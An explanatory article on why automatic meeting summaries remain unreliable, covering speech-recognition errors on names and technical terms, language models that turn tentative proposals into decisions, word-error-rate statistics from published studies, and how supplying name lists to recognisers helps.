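# Why fully automatic meeting summaries remain unreliable: misheard names and invented content

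## What does an automatic meeting summariser do, and what must minutes get right?

An automatic meeting summariser is software that writes a short account of what was said in a meeting. Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Zoom all offer one, and smaller companies such as Otter and Fireflies sell their own. A summariser usually has two main parts. Automatic speech recognition (ASR), or "the recogniser", turns the recorded speech into a transcript, and a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, condenses the transcript into notes or minutes. The recogniser gets words wrong, especially names and technical terms, and the language model can write fluent sentences about things nobody said.

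The demand for such software is easy to understand. In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) surveyed developers in automotive research departments, who reported spending about half their working time in meetings and estimated that only 38.5% of those meetings have minutes. They most often cited lack of time, and eight wrote that it is difficult to discuss and take minutes at once. These figures are guesses by about 40 respondents, and they varied widely. If they are roughly right, automatic notes will often be the only written record of a meeting, with no human minutes to check them against.

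### From speech to notes

An automatic meeting summariser starts with a recording. In an online meeting, most participants have a microphone close to the mouth. Some platforms store a separate channel for each participant, while others mix all the voices into one. For *ELITR Minuting Corpus*, Nedoluzhko, Singh and colleagues (2022) collected recordings of both kinds, along with a few from meetings in a room with a single microphone in the middle. Their speech recogniser often produced poor transcripts, which they attributed to non-native speakers, uneven recording conditions and specialist vocabulary.

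The recogniser's job is to write down the words, and the standard measure of how well it does so is the word error rate (WER). An evaluator lines up the automatic transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser replaced with others (substitutions, S), the words it dropped (deletions, D) and the words it added (insertions, I). With N as the number of words that people actually spoke,

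WER = (S + D + I) / N

A transcript with six substitutions, three deletions and one insertion in a passage of 100 spoken words therefore has a WER of (6 + 3 + 1) / 100, or 10%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. All words are weighted equally, so an error in "the" counts as much as an error in a surname.

Baeuerle and colleagues built a working chain for their engineers, with OpenAI's open-source model Whisper as the recogniser, and measured this rate. The WER was 0.23, or roughly one error for every four words, on a well-recorded presentation by one person. It rose to 0.65 on a recording that mixed a presentation with a discussion among several people. Trial users also noticed that the software got their technical vocabulary wrong. For example, it wrote "centering" for "sintering", a way of fusing powder into a solid by heat.

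Diarisation is the step of working out how many people speak and who speaks when. Software may do it before, during or after recognising the words. Minutes depend heavily on it because people at meetings seldom name themselves. When somebody says "I'll take that one", often only the voice or the audio channel shows who has taken the task. The recogniser that Nedoluzhko and colleagues used did no diarisation, so hired annotators split the text into utterances, marked the speakers and corrected the words. This took about four times as long as the meeting. Few offices will spend four hours correcting the transcript of a one-hour meeting, so in ordinary use the language model gets the uncorrected version.

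The model receives the transcript together with a prompt, an instruction in plain language that can be very simple. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (Shinde, Besacier and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest for software that writes minutes. For their own baseline, the researchers just asked GPT-4 to summarise the meeting in five to ten bullet points. An average one-hour meeting comes to around 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. If a transcript is too long to process at once, software can feed it to the model in pieces and have the model revise its draft after each one. The engineers' tool, which used GPT-4o, worked this way. In the project meetings of the AutoMin test set, transcripts averaged about 6,550 words and the human-written minutes 429, so with either method about fourteen words in fifteen have to be cut.

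Nearly all current systems produce abstractive summaries, which are written in new sentences, rather than extractive ones, which are assembled from quoted passages. *Summarizing Speech*, a survey of the field by Retkowski, Züfle and colleagues (2025), found that abstractive methods now dominate and that people tend to prefer their output when the source is speech. This is unsurprising, since raw speech is full of false starts and repetitions and is hard to read. But an abstractive summary can contain a sentence that matches nothing in the transcript, whereas an extractive summary only quotes the transcript, though it may pick the wrong passage or repeat a misheard word.

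Researchers use the term "hallucination" for output that the input does not support. This includes transcript text that matches no speech and summary statements that have no basis in the transcript. An omission is something important that somebody said but the summary leaves out.

Some information is lost between the two parts of the chain even when the recogniser gets every word right. Retkowski and colleagues point out that intonation and emphasis carry meaning, and a transcript often loses them. For example, a reluctant "fine" looks the same in a transcript as a glad one. Researchers are developing systems that summarise directly from the audio, but the two-part chain remains common.

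The last step is delivery, and settings determine who gets the notes. By default, Zoom sends them to the host, who can edit them before sharing them, but a host can also have them sent automatically to every invitee, according to Stony Brook University's *Sharing Zoom AI Companion Meeting Summaries*. Google also offers to send notes to all invited guests, meaning everyone on the calendar invitation, whether or not they attended. Microsoft's *Recap a Teams meeting* describes the intended reader as someone who was double-booked or out of town and asks Copilot, the company's AI assistant, what they missed and whether they were given anything to do. Google and Microsoft both warn that the output may be inaccurate. People who missed the meeting most need that warning, but they are the least able to spot errors because they heard none of the discussion.

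The notes can also be several steps removed from the original speech. Microsoft has previewed recaps translated into each participant's language, and audio recaps that condense up to eight meetings into one podcast-like summary. Microsoft's notice *AI meeting recap without transcript to meet compliance policies* (2026) scheduled for October 2026 a version that writes a recap without saving a transcript or recording, for organisations whose rules restrict keeping transcripts. A reader who doubts a line in such a recap can check it only against other people's notes and memories.

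### What minutes have to contain

Much of this output is used as minutes, which must meet stricter requirements than a summary. Minutes have no universal format, but Lewis Silkin's *Are your board minutes up to scratch* (2016) reports the minimum that the British governance institute ICSA set for company boards: the key points of the discussion, the decisions, the reasons for them and the agreed actions. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *What are minutes and why do we need them?* explains that board minutes also serve as legal evidence of what directors decided, and that British company law requires companies to keep them for at least ten years.

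An ordinary project meeting has no such legal duties, but its minutes still have to let people act. They need to record the decisions, the tasks (who does what, by when) and the points that remain open. The ICAEW's *The importance of board minutes in your charity*, guidance from an accountants' institute, stresses the actions above all, because minutes make it possible to assign a task to someone and later hold that person to it. This is hard to do if the task has no name attached. To protect privacy, the prompt in the engineers' tool instructed GPT-4o to leave out personal data such as names.

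Open points need as much care as decisions. The decisions section of Google's note-taker sorts outcomes into four states: aligned, needs further discussion, disagreed and shelved. Only "aligned" means that people can go ahead. A note that records an outcome in the wrong state can therefore do harm even if every name and figure in it is correct.

Nedoluzhko and colleagues distinguish meeting summaries, which convey the central ideas in coherent prose and may drop side issues, from minutes, which aim to cover all the topics and bring out the action points. Minutes don't need to be very fluent, and a bulleted list will do. The two can be useful together. In tests of a recap system that used a language model, *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023) found that a full summary of the discussion helped readers make sense of the key points and tasks the system had flagged. But a wrong name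 is more serious in minutes, where it can assign a task to the wrong person, than in a summary, which may still give a fair idea of the meeting.

Human minute-takers do not agree with one another either, and a fair judgement of the software has to allow for that. Nedoluzhko and colleagues had minutes from between eight and eleven people for each of three meetings. Expert readers judged 26 of these sets and found 24 acceptable, although the sets differed in what they included. Some differences are harmless matters of taste, but people can also differ over whether a group has settled something. In one published example, two annotators wrote minutes of the same discussion about conference presentations. One recorded an agreement on a pre-recorded presentation, while the other recorded only that presentations "can be pre-recorded".

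### A constructed example

The following case is constructed. It shows one sentence from a meeting as it passes through the chain.

| Stage | Text |
| --- | --- |
| What the speaker says | Maybe Eilidh could move the Tarvos launch to the ninth of March, if the supplier agrees. |
| Transcript | Maybe Hayley could move the Harvest launch to the ninth of March, if the supplier agrees. |
| Summary | Decision: Hayley will move the Harvest launch to 9 March. |

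Eilidh is a Scottish first name, pronounced "AY-lee", and Tarvos is the name of a project. Both are named entities, meaning names of particular people, organisations, places, products or projects. Some labelling schemes also count dates and amounts. The recogniser replaced each name with a more familiar word that sounds similar. It got the other fourteen words right, so the WER of the sentence is 2/16, or 12.5%. A transcript that had "a launch" and "a supplier" in place of "the launch" and "the supplier" would have the same WER but mislead nobody, so researchers also compute a separate error rate for names and rare words.

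The word "Decision", unlike the misheard words, came from the language model. The transcript it received still contained "maybe", "could" and "if the supplier agrees". The model presented a tentative proposal as settled, which is a hallucination, and left out the need for the supplier's consent, which is an omission. (Researchers divide summary errors more finely than this.) Perfect speech recognition would not have prevented the false decision. A more careful language model would have kept the "maybe", but it would probably still have written "Hayley" and "Harvest", because it had no access to the audio.

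The finished line is short and grammatical, and the date is correct. If the company employs a Hayley and runs a project called Harvest, a colleague who missed the meeting has no reason to question it. Hayley may start to move a launch that nobody discussed. If Eilidh was also absent, she will not learn from the notes that anybody had her in mind.

### The meetings that researchers test on

To measure how often such things happen, researchers need meetings with a reliable transcript and a good summary, and organisations rarely publish theirs. Much of the research therefore uses the same few collections. *ICSI Meeting Speech* (Janin, Edwards and colleagues, 2004) contains recordings of 75 real meetings, most of them weekly, held by research teams at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley between 2000 and 2002. The 72 hours of recordings include 53 speakers, many of them non-native.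 Each speaker wore a microphone, and six more lay on the table. The AMI corpus has 100 hours of meetings in English, mostly among non-native speakers (Carletta, 2006, *Announcing the AMI Meeting Corpus*). About a third would have taken place anyway. In the rest, groups of four play a design team that develops a television remote control over a day. The corpus includes human-written summaries of about 200 words each, with headings for the abstract, decisions, problems and actions, in terms that somebody who was absent can follow (AMI Corpus, *Annotation*). That is close to what minutes require, but the role play limits what people talk about, according to Idiap's *AMI Meeting Corpus*, and presumably also the range of names they mention.

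Zhong, Yin and colleagues (2021) built *QMSum* from 196 meetings in these two collections and 36 committee meetings of the Welsh and Canadian parliaments. They doubted that one short summary could serve every reader of a long meeting, since one may want the decisions and another a colleague's opinion of the design. Their annotators therefore wrote 1,808 summaries, each answering a particular query. The ELITR Minuting Corpus, from Nedoluzhko and colleagues, is the closest to everyday office practice. It contains 120 English and 59 Czech meetings, about 180 hours in all, largely from real technical projects, and most have two or more independent sets of minutes. To protect the participants, its publishers withheld the audio and replaced the names of people, organisations and projects with codes such as PERSON10. The corpus therefore cannot be used to test how a speech recogniser transcribes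 names such as Eilidh or Tarvos, or how a language model handles them.

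## Why does speech recognition miss names and technical terms when it gets most words right?

The best speech recognisers on a public leaderboard now have a word error rate of about 4.4%, compared with 20 to 30% for the best systems of 2005, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026). They get names and technical terms wrong much more often. A recogniser relies on language patterns learned in training as well as on the sound, and it learns little about words that are rare in its training data.

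### How a recogniser chooses its words

Older recognisers worked from a fixed list of words. As Huber and Waibel (2025) explain in *Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition*, these systems scored each possible sequence of words by multiplying the probability that those words would produce the recorded sound by the probability that anyone would say them. A word that wasn't on the list could not appear in the transcript unless engineers added it to the list.

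Modern recognisers do both jobs in a single neural network. Like language models, they write in tokens. One recogniser, for example, writes "alligator" as "all", "ig", "at" and "or". At each step the network calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1}; X)

Here Y_t is the next token, Y_0 to Y_{t−1} are the tokens written so far (Y_0 marks the start), and X is the audio. The recogniser repeats the calculation for each token and looks for the text with the highest overall probability, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

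Such a recogniser could in principle write any name, because fragments can be combined to spell anything. Huber and Waibel give two reasons why it often fails to. First, while training on transcribed speech, the network also learns which word sequences are likely, so it still applies the old P(Y) internally. Second, many names don't follow the language's usual rules for how sounds are spelled.

The old two-part score helps explain why a rare word loses to a common one. In the constructed example, the recogniser wrote "Harvest" for "Tarvos". Suppose, using invented numbers, that the sound fits "Tarvos" 20 times better but "Harvest" is 10,000 times as likely to follow "the". Multiplying the two probabilities puts "Harvest" ahead by 500 to one. A modern network does not keep the two factors apart, but it too penalises a slightly worse match in sound less than a very unlikely word.

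The surrounding text usually helps a system recognize ordinary words. Ennis (2026), in *Modulate ML Team Announces New Public Entity Transcription Benchmark*, a post from a company that sells speech recognition, gives the example of "I'll see you on ___day", where only seven words fit. But after "I'll send it to", thousands of surnames fit, and nothing in the sentence indicates which is right.

The errors usually sound like the words they replace. Harrington and colleagues ran CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper, on good recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester in conversation. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts. Substitutions were the most common type and often affected verbs and proper nouns. Most of the wrong words sounded similar to the right ones, but most also changed the meaning. Some errors produce obvious nonsense, while others leave a sentence that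 reads well. A writer quoted in Speech Technology's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition* dictated an article about northern Japan and got "I knew" for "Ainu", a people who live there.

A recogniser also seldom leaves a gap where speech is unclear. The conversations contained 69 passages that Harrington and colleagues could not make out. CrisperWhisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking that anything was missing.

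### Names whose sound does not settle their spelling

Some names have several spellings and one pronunciation. Catherine, Katherine and Kathryn sound alike, so a recogniser can get every sound right and still write the wrong spelling. This is a constant difficulty in Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation. Alibaba's *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes training examples built around names that sound the same. The examples included earlier conversation that sometimes pointed to the right name and sometimes to a wrong one, so that the recogniser would learn to use such clues without copying them blindly.

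Other names, such as Ennis's examples Worcester and Nguyen, have a single accepted spelling that nobody could work out from the sound. A recogniser can spell such a name correctly if it appeared often enough in the training data. Otherwise the recogniser has to spell by general rules, and the result may change from one sentence to the next. Huber and Waibel collected cases of this kind that their adapted version of Whisper got wrong even with the correct spelling on a word list. "Lottia", a genus of sea snails, came out as "Lodea" in one utterance and "Latia" in another. The surname "Lenstra" became "Lindstra" and "Lunster". In meeting notes, such variation could make one person or project look like two.

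Names from other languages add a further difficulty. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022), a paper on speech translation, proposes three causes of errors in people's names: how rare the name is in the training data, the nationality of the person named, and the nationality of the speaker. Languages spell sounds differently, and a name may contain a sound that the recogniser's main language lacks. A speaker with another first language may pronounce the name differently again. All three causes can apply at once, for instance when a French engineer mentions a Polish colleague at a meeting held in English.

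Speech recognisers can turn acronyms and codes into familiar words or brands. In one of Huber and Waibel's recordings, the framework name "PIPOW" became "PayPal". *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026), a study from the note-taking company Otter, gives the example of "pacs.008", an identifier from a standard for payment messages, which a recogniser wrote as "PAX eight". Recognisers can also mistake a company's name for an ordinary word, so "Chime" may appear in lower case.

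A product launched after the training data was collected cannot appear in that data. To keep up with new terms, Alibaba's team gathers them from fields such as finance and health care, has a language model write sentences that contain them, and trains the recogniser on synthetic speech made from these sentences. This may help with public names, but it does not help with a project name like Tarvos if that name appears only in one company's internal documents.

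### How error depends on frequency in training

In *OWSM-Biasing*, Sudo, Fujita and colleagues (2025) examined how errors relate to word frequency by testing OWSM v3.1, an open model similar to Whisper, on audiobook recordings. The model had trouble with words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training data, especially those that occurred fewer than 50 times. These rare words made up 90% of the different words in the data, while "the" and "and" each occurred more than 100,000 times.

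Rare words in this sense include some that every adult knows. In one sentence, the model wrote "allicator" for "alligator", "brammel" for "brahman" and "word it" for "verdict". The first two are not real words, so a recogniser does not always substitute a common word. When none fits well enough, it may assemble a plausible spelling from fragments.

Making the model larger reduced errors, but the error rate on rare words was still about four times the overall rate. On the clearer recordings, the small version got 3.9% of all words and 15.5% of rare words wrong. A version with about fifteen times as many parameters got 2.6% of all words and 10.6% of rare words wrong.

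These figures show a correlation with frequency, but rare words might also be harder for other reasons, such as length. An experiment at Stimuler, an Indian company that makes English-learning software, gives more direct evidence that exposure during training matters. In *Beyond WER*, Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026) trained two copies of the same model on equal amounts of speech, one on a random sample and the other on utterances that simple rules had picked out as likely to contain names. On new recordings, the second copy got 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points more of the names right, depending on the speakers' region.

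### Why a low error rate can hide missed names

Researchers who care about names calculate the word error rate (WER) twice, once for the words on a chosen list, here rare words and names (the biased WER), and once for all other words (the unbiased WER). The terms come from context biasing, which means giving the recogniser a list of expected words, but researchers can also use a list only for scoring, without giving it to the recogniser.

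Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, report that Whisper large-v2, a model from 2022, got 4.95% of ordinary words and 48.07% of rare words wrong on speech from YouTube when working without a list. Its overall word error rate was 5.79%, which gives little indication that nearly half of the rare words were wrong.

The three figures are enough to work out how rare the rare words were. If p is their share of all the words spoken, then

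overall WER = p × biased WER + (1 − p) × unbiased WER

and therefore

p = (5.79 − 4.95) / (48.07 − 4.95) = 0.84 / 43.12 ≈ 0.019

Rare words were thus about 2% of the total, which is consistent with a rough count. Huber and Waibel's 2025 paper lists 8,510 occurrences of rare words in the same 47.8 hours of speech, which would contain about 430,000 words at 150 words a minute.

Rare words make up such a small share of the total that they can barely affect the overall error rate. Whisper's WER would have been 4.85% if it had got all of them right and 6.80% if it had got all of them wrong, a difference of less than two percentage points.

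The same calculation works for the other recordings in the study. The last column is derived from the published rates.

| Speech | Ordinary words wrong | Rare words wrong | Overall WER | Share of rare words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | 4.95% | 48.07% | 5.79% | 2% |
| Audiobooks, clearer recordings | 2.63% | 23.33% | 3.66% | 5% |
| Audiobooks, harder recordings | 5.99% | 36.90% | 7.82% | 6% |
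| Company earnings calls (Earnings-21) | 12.69% | 18.73% | 13.52% | 14% |

Rare words went wrong almost ten times as often as ordinary ones on YouTube speech, but only one and a half times as often on earnings calls. The difference is partly because Whisper made more errors on the calls in general, and partly because the rare words were chosen differently. For the calls, Huber and Waibel used existing labels for people, organisations, places, products, laws and acronyms, which can include well-known names. For YouTube, they kept words that occurred at least four times but in only one video. The 48% for YouTube therefore describes vocabulary specific to a single recording, and a company's internal project names are probably closer to that than to the names in an earnings call.

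Huber and Waibel tested only utterances that contained at least one rare word. Many utterances in a complete meeting contain none, so rare words would be an even smaller share of the total, and errors on them would affect the overall WER even less.

In newer products too, errors on names add little to the overall word error rate (WER) because names are a small share of the words. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current recognisers on dictated messages in which names made up 183 of 10,776 words. Deepgram's recogniser got names right 9.7 percentage points less often than other words, but this added only about 0.2 points to its WER.

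A buyer who compares recognisers by WER may therefore choose badly. For *VoiceCodeBench* (2026), Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues had 85 people dictate workplace texts containing 1,482 items such as codes, amounts, addresses and technical terms, and ran the recordings through 19 systems. The system with the lowest WER, a version of AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro, ranked twelfth for getting these items right. Across all 19 systems, the two rankings were only weakly related.

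### What current recognisers get right

Published results for current recognisers vary widely, mainly because researchers tested different names in different kinds of speech. The company AssemblyAI also publishes its own product's error rates for each type of item, and these are best read alongside the independent tests.

| Source (all 2026) | Speech | What counted | Share right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
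| Mansoor and colleagues | Dictation by one person | Names of people, products and apps | 81–93% across eleven systems |
| AssemblyAI | The company's own test | Names | 89% (Universal-3.6 Pro Realtime) |
| Husain and colleagues | Learners of English in three regions | All named entities | 79–81% (AssemblyAI Universal-3-Pro) |
| Porada and colleagues | Synthetic meetings | Technical terms, acronyms and product names | 68% (OpenAI), 81% (Gemini) |
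| Ennis | Real public meetings in the US | Less common names of people | 56% (Deepgram nova-3), 61% (Modulate) |

The gap between the top and bottom rows can be explained by differences in the names and recordings tested. Mansoor and colleagues used messages with names such as Maria and Notion, which appear often in any recogniser's training data. When the speaker read in a quiet room, none of the systems did clearly worse on names than on other words. Much of the difference between names and other words came from messages recorded in a whisper or with a fan running. Ennis left out easy first names such as David and Jim, and used recordings of council and legislative meetings, where people talk over one another. About two in five of the remaining names were wrong.

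The public meetings most closely resemble what an automatic minute-taker would handle, but the figures come from Modulate, which was comparing its product with a competitor's. Software labelled the names, and only one person checked the labels. Ennis also left off Deepgram's option for supplying expected names, and says that using it would probably have raised the score. Still, Modulate's own recogniser also did poorly on people's names, and the company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's errors.

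Error rates for names also depend on the scoring rules. Ennis required the full name in its correct spelling, so "Newt Gingrick" counted as wrong. Other researchers accept a misspelling that sounds right. A reader of minutes would probably recognise "Gingrick", but software that looks up the name in a staff directory might not find a match.

Error rates vary widely by type of item. In AssemblyAI's figures, the recogniser missed 10.9% of names and 10.0% of codes and IDs, but only 2.4% of phone numbers, where each position can hold only one of ten digits. Baumgartner and colleagues found that the 19 systems together got 94% of numbers, dates and measurements right, and 92% of acronyms, spelled-out sequences and technical terms. They got only 66% of web and network addresses right, since one missing dot makes an address useless. The speakers in that study dictated carefully and often said the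 symbols aloud, and the texts contained only 18 names of people or teams, so the results are weak evidence about names in conversation.

In unscripted speech, recognisers get technical terms wrong more often than grammatical words such as "the" and "of". In *PAREDA* (2026), which contains discussions of language-technology research among speakers with various accents, a recogniser's average error rate was 45.8% for technical words and 7.6% for grammatical words. The sample was small, with 35 errors in 117 occurrences of technical words. Counting every occurrence equally gives an error rate of 30%, which is still several times the rate for grammatical words.

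Porada and colleagues found a similar pattern in synthetic meetings. Working from the audio alone, an OpenAI system recovered 68% of the technical terms and a Gemini system 81%, even though both used a language model to correct jargon. The gap was wider for numbers and dates, where the OpenAI system recovered 68% and the Gemini system 96%. Synthetic voices lack much of the messiness of real conversation, and the researchers warn against applying the exact figures to real meetings.

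### Whose names and whose voices

Recognition is also less reliable for some speakers than for others, even for ordinary words. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM on speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. The mean WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Mexican American speakers. In *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025), Whisper's mean error was 0.6% for one American speaker and between 3.6% and 6.1% for four speakers whose first language was Chinese.

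The difference between groups of speakers can be larger for names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of 29 San Francisco street names, then ran the recordings through 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for speakers with a different primary language. Everybody read the same names, and the researchers checked that the pronunciations were recognisable, so the difference comes from how the models handled the voices.

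Averaged over all speakers and models, 44% of the street names were wrong. *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a later summary by Together AI, gives 39%. These averages overstate the problem for a good modern recogniser, because the 15 models include several small, old versions of Whisper. The largest version of Whisper got 27% of the street names wrong, with a word error rate (WER) of 14%. The test phrase also gave the models almost no context, though telling some of them in advance to expect an address hardly helped.

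Such names are not unusual even in an English-speaking country. When Zhou and colleagues had a language model classify some 177,000 American street names by origin, a third came from other languages. They also reduced the difference in accuracy between speakers by training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings, in which a voice generator pronounced English street names with the sounds of other languages. This raised accuracy by nearly 60%, in relative terms, for speakers whose primary language was not English.

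Speech recognisers also often get African names wrong. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), most models had a WER above 40% on a collection of African names. Error rates also varied by the speaker's country. Microsoft's Azure recogniser had a WER of 17.6% with Kenyan speakers and 26.4% with Nigerian speakers.

The problems caused by accents and rare names probably make each other worse. In the formula, each token depends on the text already written, so when the recogniser gets a speaker's ordinary words wrong, it has worse context for predicting the name that follows. This may have happened to a British speaker in *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) who asked about spending at Tesco. The transcript read "Hi Monte Santesco last year", although Tesco is Britain's largest supermarket chain and its name is unlikely to be rare in training data. An accent can even produce a name that nobody said. In an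 earlier study that Harrington and colleagues describe, "dessert", spoken with a West Yorkshire accent, became "Giza".

People who transcribe by hand also have trouble with unfamiliar names. At Stimuler, professional annotators misspelled local foods and bands they did not know. Husain and colleagues therefore treated transcripts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as correct and had a person check a sample of 750. If Gemini got a name wrong, a recogniser that got it right would be marked wrong.

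### Is the gap closing?

Huber and Waibel (2026) tested Whisper large-v2 and three newer speech language models, which take audio and a text prompt together, on the same recordings. On audiobooks, which have clearer audio, the best of the newer models, Qwen3-Omni, got 11.7% of rare words wrong, against Whisper's 23.3%. But all three did worse than Whisper on earnings calls and on YouTube speech, where they got 51.6% to 60.2% of rare words wrong, against Whisper's 48.1%. Better results on read speech, which many benchmarks use, may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy in meetings.

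In the tests by Husain and colleagues, AssemblyAI's commercial system, Universal-3-Pro, had a WER 21 to 25% lower than Whisper's in relative terms, but it missed only 0 to 9% fewer names. Some of the improvement in WER came from the newer system writing down more of the "um"s and "uh"s that the reference transcripts contained.

Dictation shows clearer progress on the items that matter. Baumgartner and colleagues found that Whisper large-v3, from 2023, missed 12.4% of the codes, terms and other items, while OpenAI's newer gpt-live-transcribe missed 8.2%. The two systems had nearly the same word error rate (WER), so the overall rate does not show this improvement.

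The gap thus seems to be closing for familiar names and for careful speech in a quiet room, but there is much less sign of this for unusual names in spontaneous conversation. More training data will probably cover more public names, but it won't include names that a company uses only internally. The recogniser needs another source for those, such as a list of participants and projects supplied before the meeting.

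## Does giving the recogniser a list of names in advance solve the problem?

A list helps a lot if it contains the names that people say. In tests by Huber and Waibel, it cut the share of rare words that Whisper got wrong in YouTube speech from 48.07% to 5.73%. But they took the lists from the correct transcripts, which nobody has before a real meeting. A list doesn't help with names that are missing from it, and the recogniser can also insert a listed name where nobody said it.

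### How a recogniser uses a list

Context biasing adds one term to the probability that a recogniser calculates for each token. With Z for the list, it becomes

P(Y_t | Y_0, …, Y_{t−1}; X; Z)

so each token now depends on the list as well as on the audio X and the text written so far. Huber and Waibel compared two ways of building this into Whisper large-v2 with the simpler method of typing the names into a prompt.

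For both Whisper methods, the researchers added new parts to the model and trained only those. The new parts first turn the spelling of each list entry into a summary vector, a row of numbers. During training, the researchers padded each list to 200 entries with distractors, words that nobody says in the passage, so that the new parts would learn to ignore most of a list.

The attention method adds a layer to each stage of the decoder, the half of Whisper that writes the text. At every token, this layer compares the decoder's current state with the summary vector of each entry, and also with a dummy vector that means "nothing on the list fits". With I_t for the state before the layer, O_t for the state after it and Z_n for the best-matching entry,

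O_t = I_t + Attn(I_t, Z_n) if an entry matches best

O_t = I_t if the dummy matches best

Attn is an attention step that picks out the tokens of the entry that are relevant at this point. The decoder still spells the name fragment by fragment, but it can now use the correct spelling as a reference. Only the best match has any effect, so a long list does little harm unless a wrong entry matches best.

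The vocabulary method, which Sudo and colleagues developed for OWSM, makes each list entry a single new token. The score of entry l at step t is

s(t, l) = (q_t · k_l) / √d

where q_t comes from the decoder's state, k_l comes from the entry's summary vector, and dividing by √d keeps the scores in a manageable range. The recogniser converts these scores and those of its ordinary tokens into probabilities together. "Tarvos" can then compete with "Harvest" as a whole word, and the recogniser can write it in one step. It can also insert a wrong name in one step.

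A speech language model needs no new parts to use a list of names, because the names go into its text prompt, but it must have learned in training how to use them. The prompt can also include other context. Huber and Waibel suggest that cues such as "Pacific Rim" could lead a model to write "Far East" where the sound might equally be "forest", but they tested only lists of words.

### Results when the list contains the right words

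The table shows the percentage of rare words that each system got wrong. In the "Right words" column, the list contains only the rare words in the passage. In the next column, it also contains 250 distractors.

| System | YouTube: no list | Right words | With 250 distractors | Earnings calls: no list | Right words | With 250 distractors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whisper, attention method | 48.07 | 16.90 | 17.23 | 18.73 | 11.74 | 11.91 |
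| Whisper, vocabulary method | 48.07 | 5.73 | 6.69 | 18.73 | 9.79 | 11.23 |
| Qwen3-ASR, prompt | 56.80 | 24.52 | 48.32 | 21.59 | 11.28 | 15.69 |
| Qwen3-Omni, prompt | 51.57 | 5.08 | 26.98 | 30.81 | 13.12 | 18.44 |
| VibeVoice-ASR, prompt | 60.19 | 4.17 | 27.92 | 24.57 | 9.39 | 16.38 |

When its prompt listed only the right words, VibeVoice-ASR had the lowest error rate on both kinds of speech. But adding 250 distractors to the list raised its error rate on YouTube speech from 4.17% to 27.92%, while the vocabulary method's rose only from 5.73% to 6.69%. Qwen3-ASR did little better with the long list than with no list.

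On earnings calls, every system still got about 10% or more of the rare words wrong. The vocabulary method got 9.79% of rare words and 12.70% of other words wrong, so rare words were no longer harder than ordinary ones. The remaining errors probably have much to do with the recordings.

The attention method was much weaker than the vocabulary method on YouTube speech. Huber and Waibel suspect this is because they trained on short recordings, while the YouTube passages averaged 27 seconds.

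More training may help models handle long lists in the prompt. *RLBR* (2026) reports that Phi-4-Multimodal, another speech language model, coped well with 100 entries but less well with longer lists, and attributes the decline to a lack of training on long contexts. After ordinary training on such lists, a further round that rewarded the model for getting rare words right cut the remaining rare-word errors by 28 to 44%.

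The order of the list can also affect recognition. The speech language models were better at recognising a word near the beginning of the prompt, so Huber and Waibel sorted all the prompts alphabetically to make the comparison fair. If a product using one of these models listed participants alphabetically, it might recognise Anna more reliably than Zoe. The two Whisper methods give the same result in any order.

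One remedy for long lists is to shorten them for each passage. Huber and Waibel asked Qwen3-Omni whether each word on the list occurred in the audio of each passage, then gave the speech language models only the words that passed. With 250 distractors on the original list, this cut VibeVoice-ASR's error rate on YouTube speech from 27.92% to 8.71%. However, the filter also removed 6% of the right words there. When the list had contained only right words, filtering it raised the error rate from 4.17% to 8.17%. Filtering also takes a lot of computation, since a list of 250 names means about 33,000 questions per hour of speech.

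Filters that need less computation also lose names. In *Enhancing the Robustness of Contextual ASR to Varying Biasing Information Volumes*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2025) filtered a list of 1,196 Chinese names of people, places and organisations. Their filter split the list into random groups, kept the best matches from each group, reshuffled them and repeated the process. It kept 92% of the names that speakers said, compared with 86% when it chose from the whole list at once.

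### Where a real list would come from

These tests are easier than real office use, because the list always contained the right word. This design is common. In *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026), for example, the test lists also contained every target word in the passage, plus random distractors. Random distractors are fairly easy to rule out, but a real staff list may include names that sound alike, such as Eilidh and Hayley.

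*Contextual Earnings-22* (Durmus, Cen and colleagues, 2026) made the test more realistic. For each 15-second clip from an earnings call, it provided one list of the names in that clip and another of the names from the whole call. *TurboBias 2.0* (Bataev, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2026) used these clips to test boosting, in which the recogniser gives a bonus to any candidate text that matches a list entry. It added a third list of the names from all the calls.

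| List | Names found | Share of the names written that were right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51.2% | 92.7% |
| All calls | 74.8% | 89.2% |
| Same call | 83.0% | 92.4% |
| Same clip | 87.0% | 95.8% |

Bataev and colleagues treat the same-call list as the realistic case, since ordinary users don't know which names will come up in a given 15 seconds. But results with even that list overstate how well the method would work in practice. Durmus and colleagues had GPT-5 extract the names from the call's transcript, so the list included every name they scored. A minute-taker has to compile the list before the call and can miss names.

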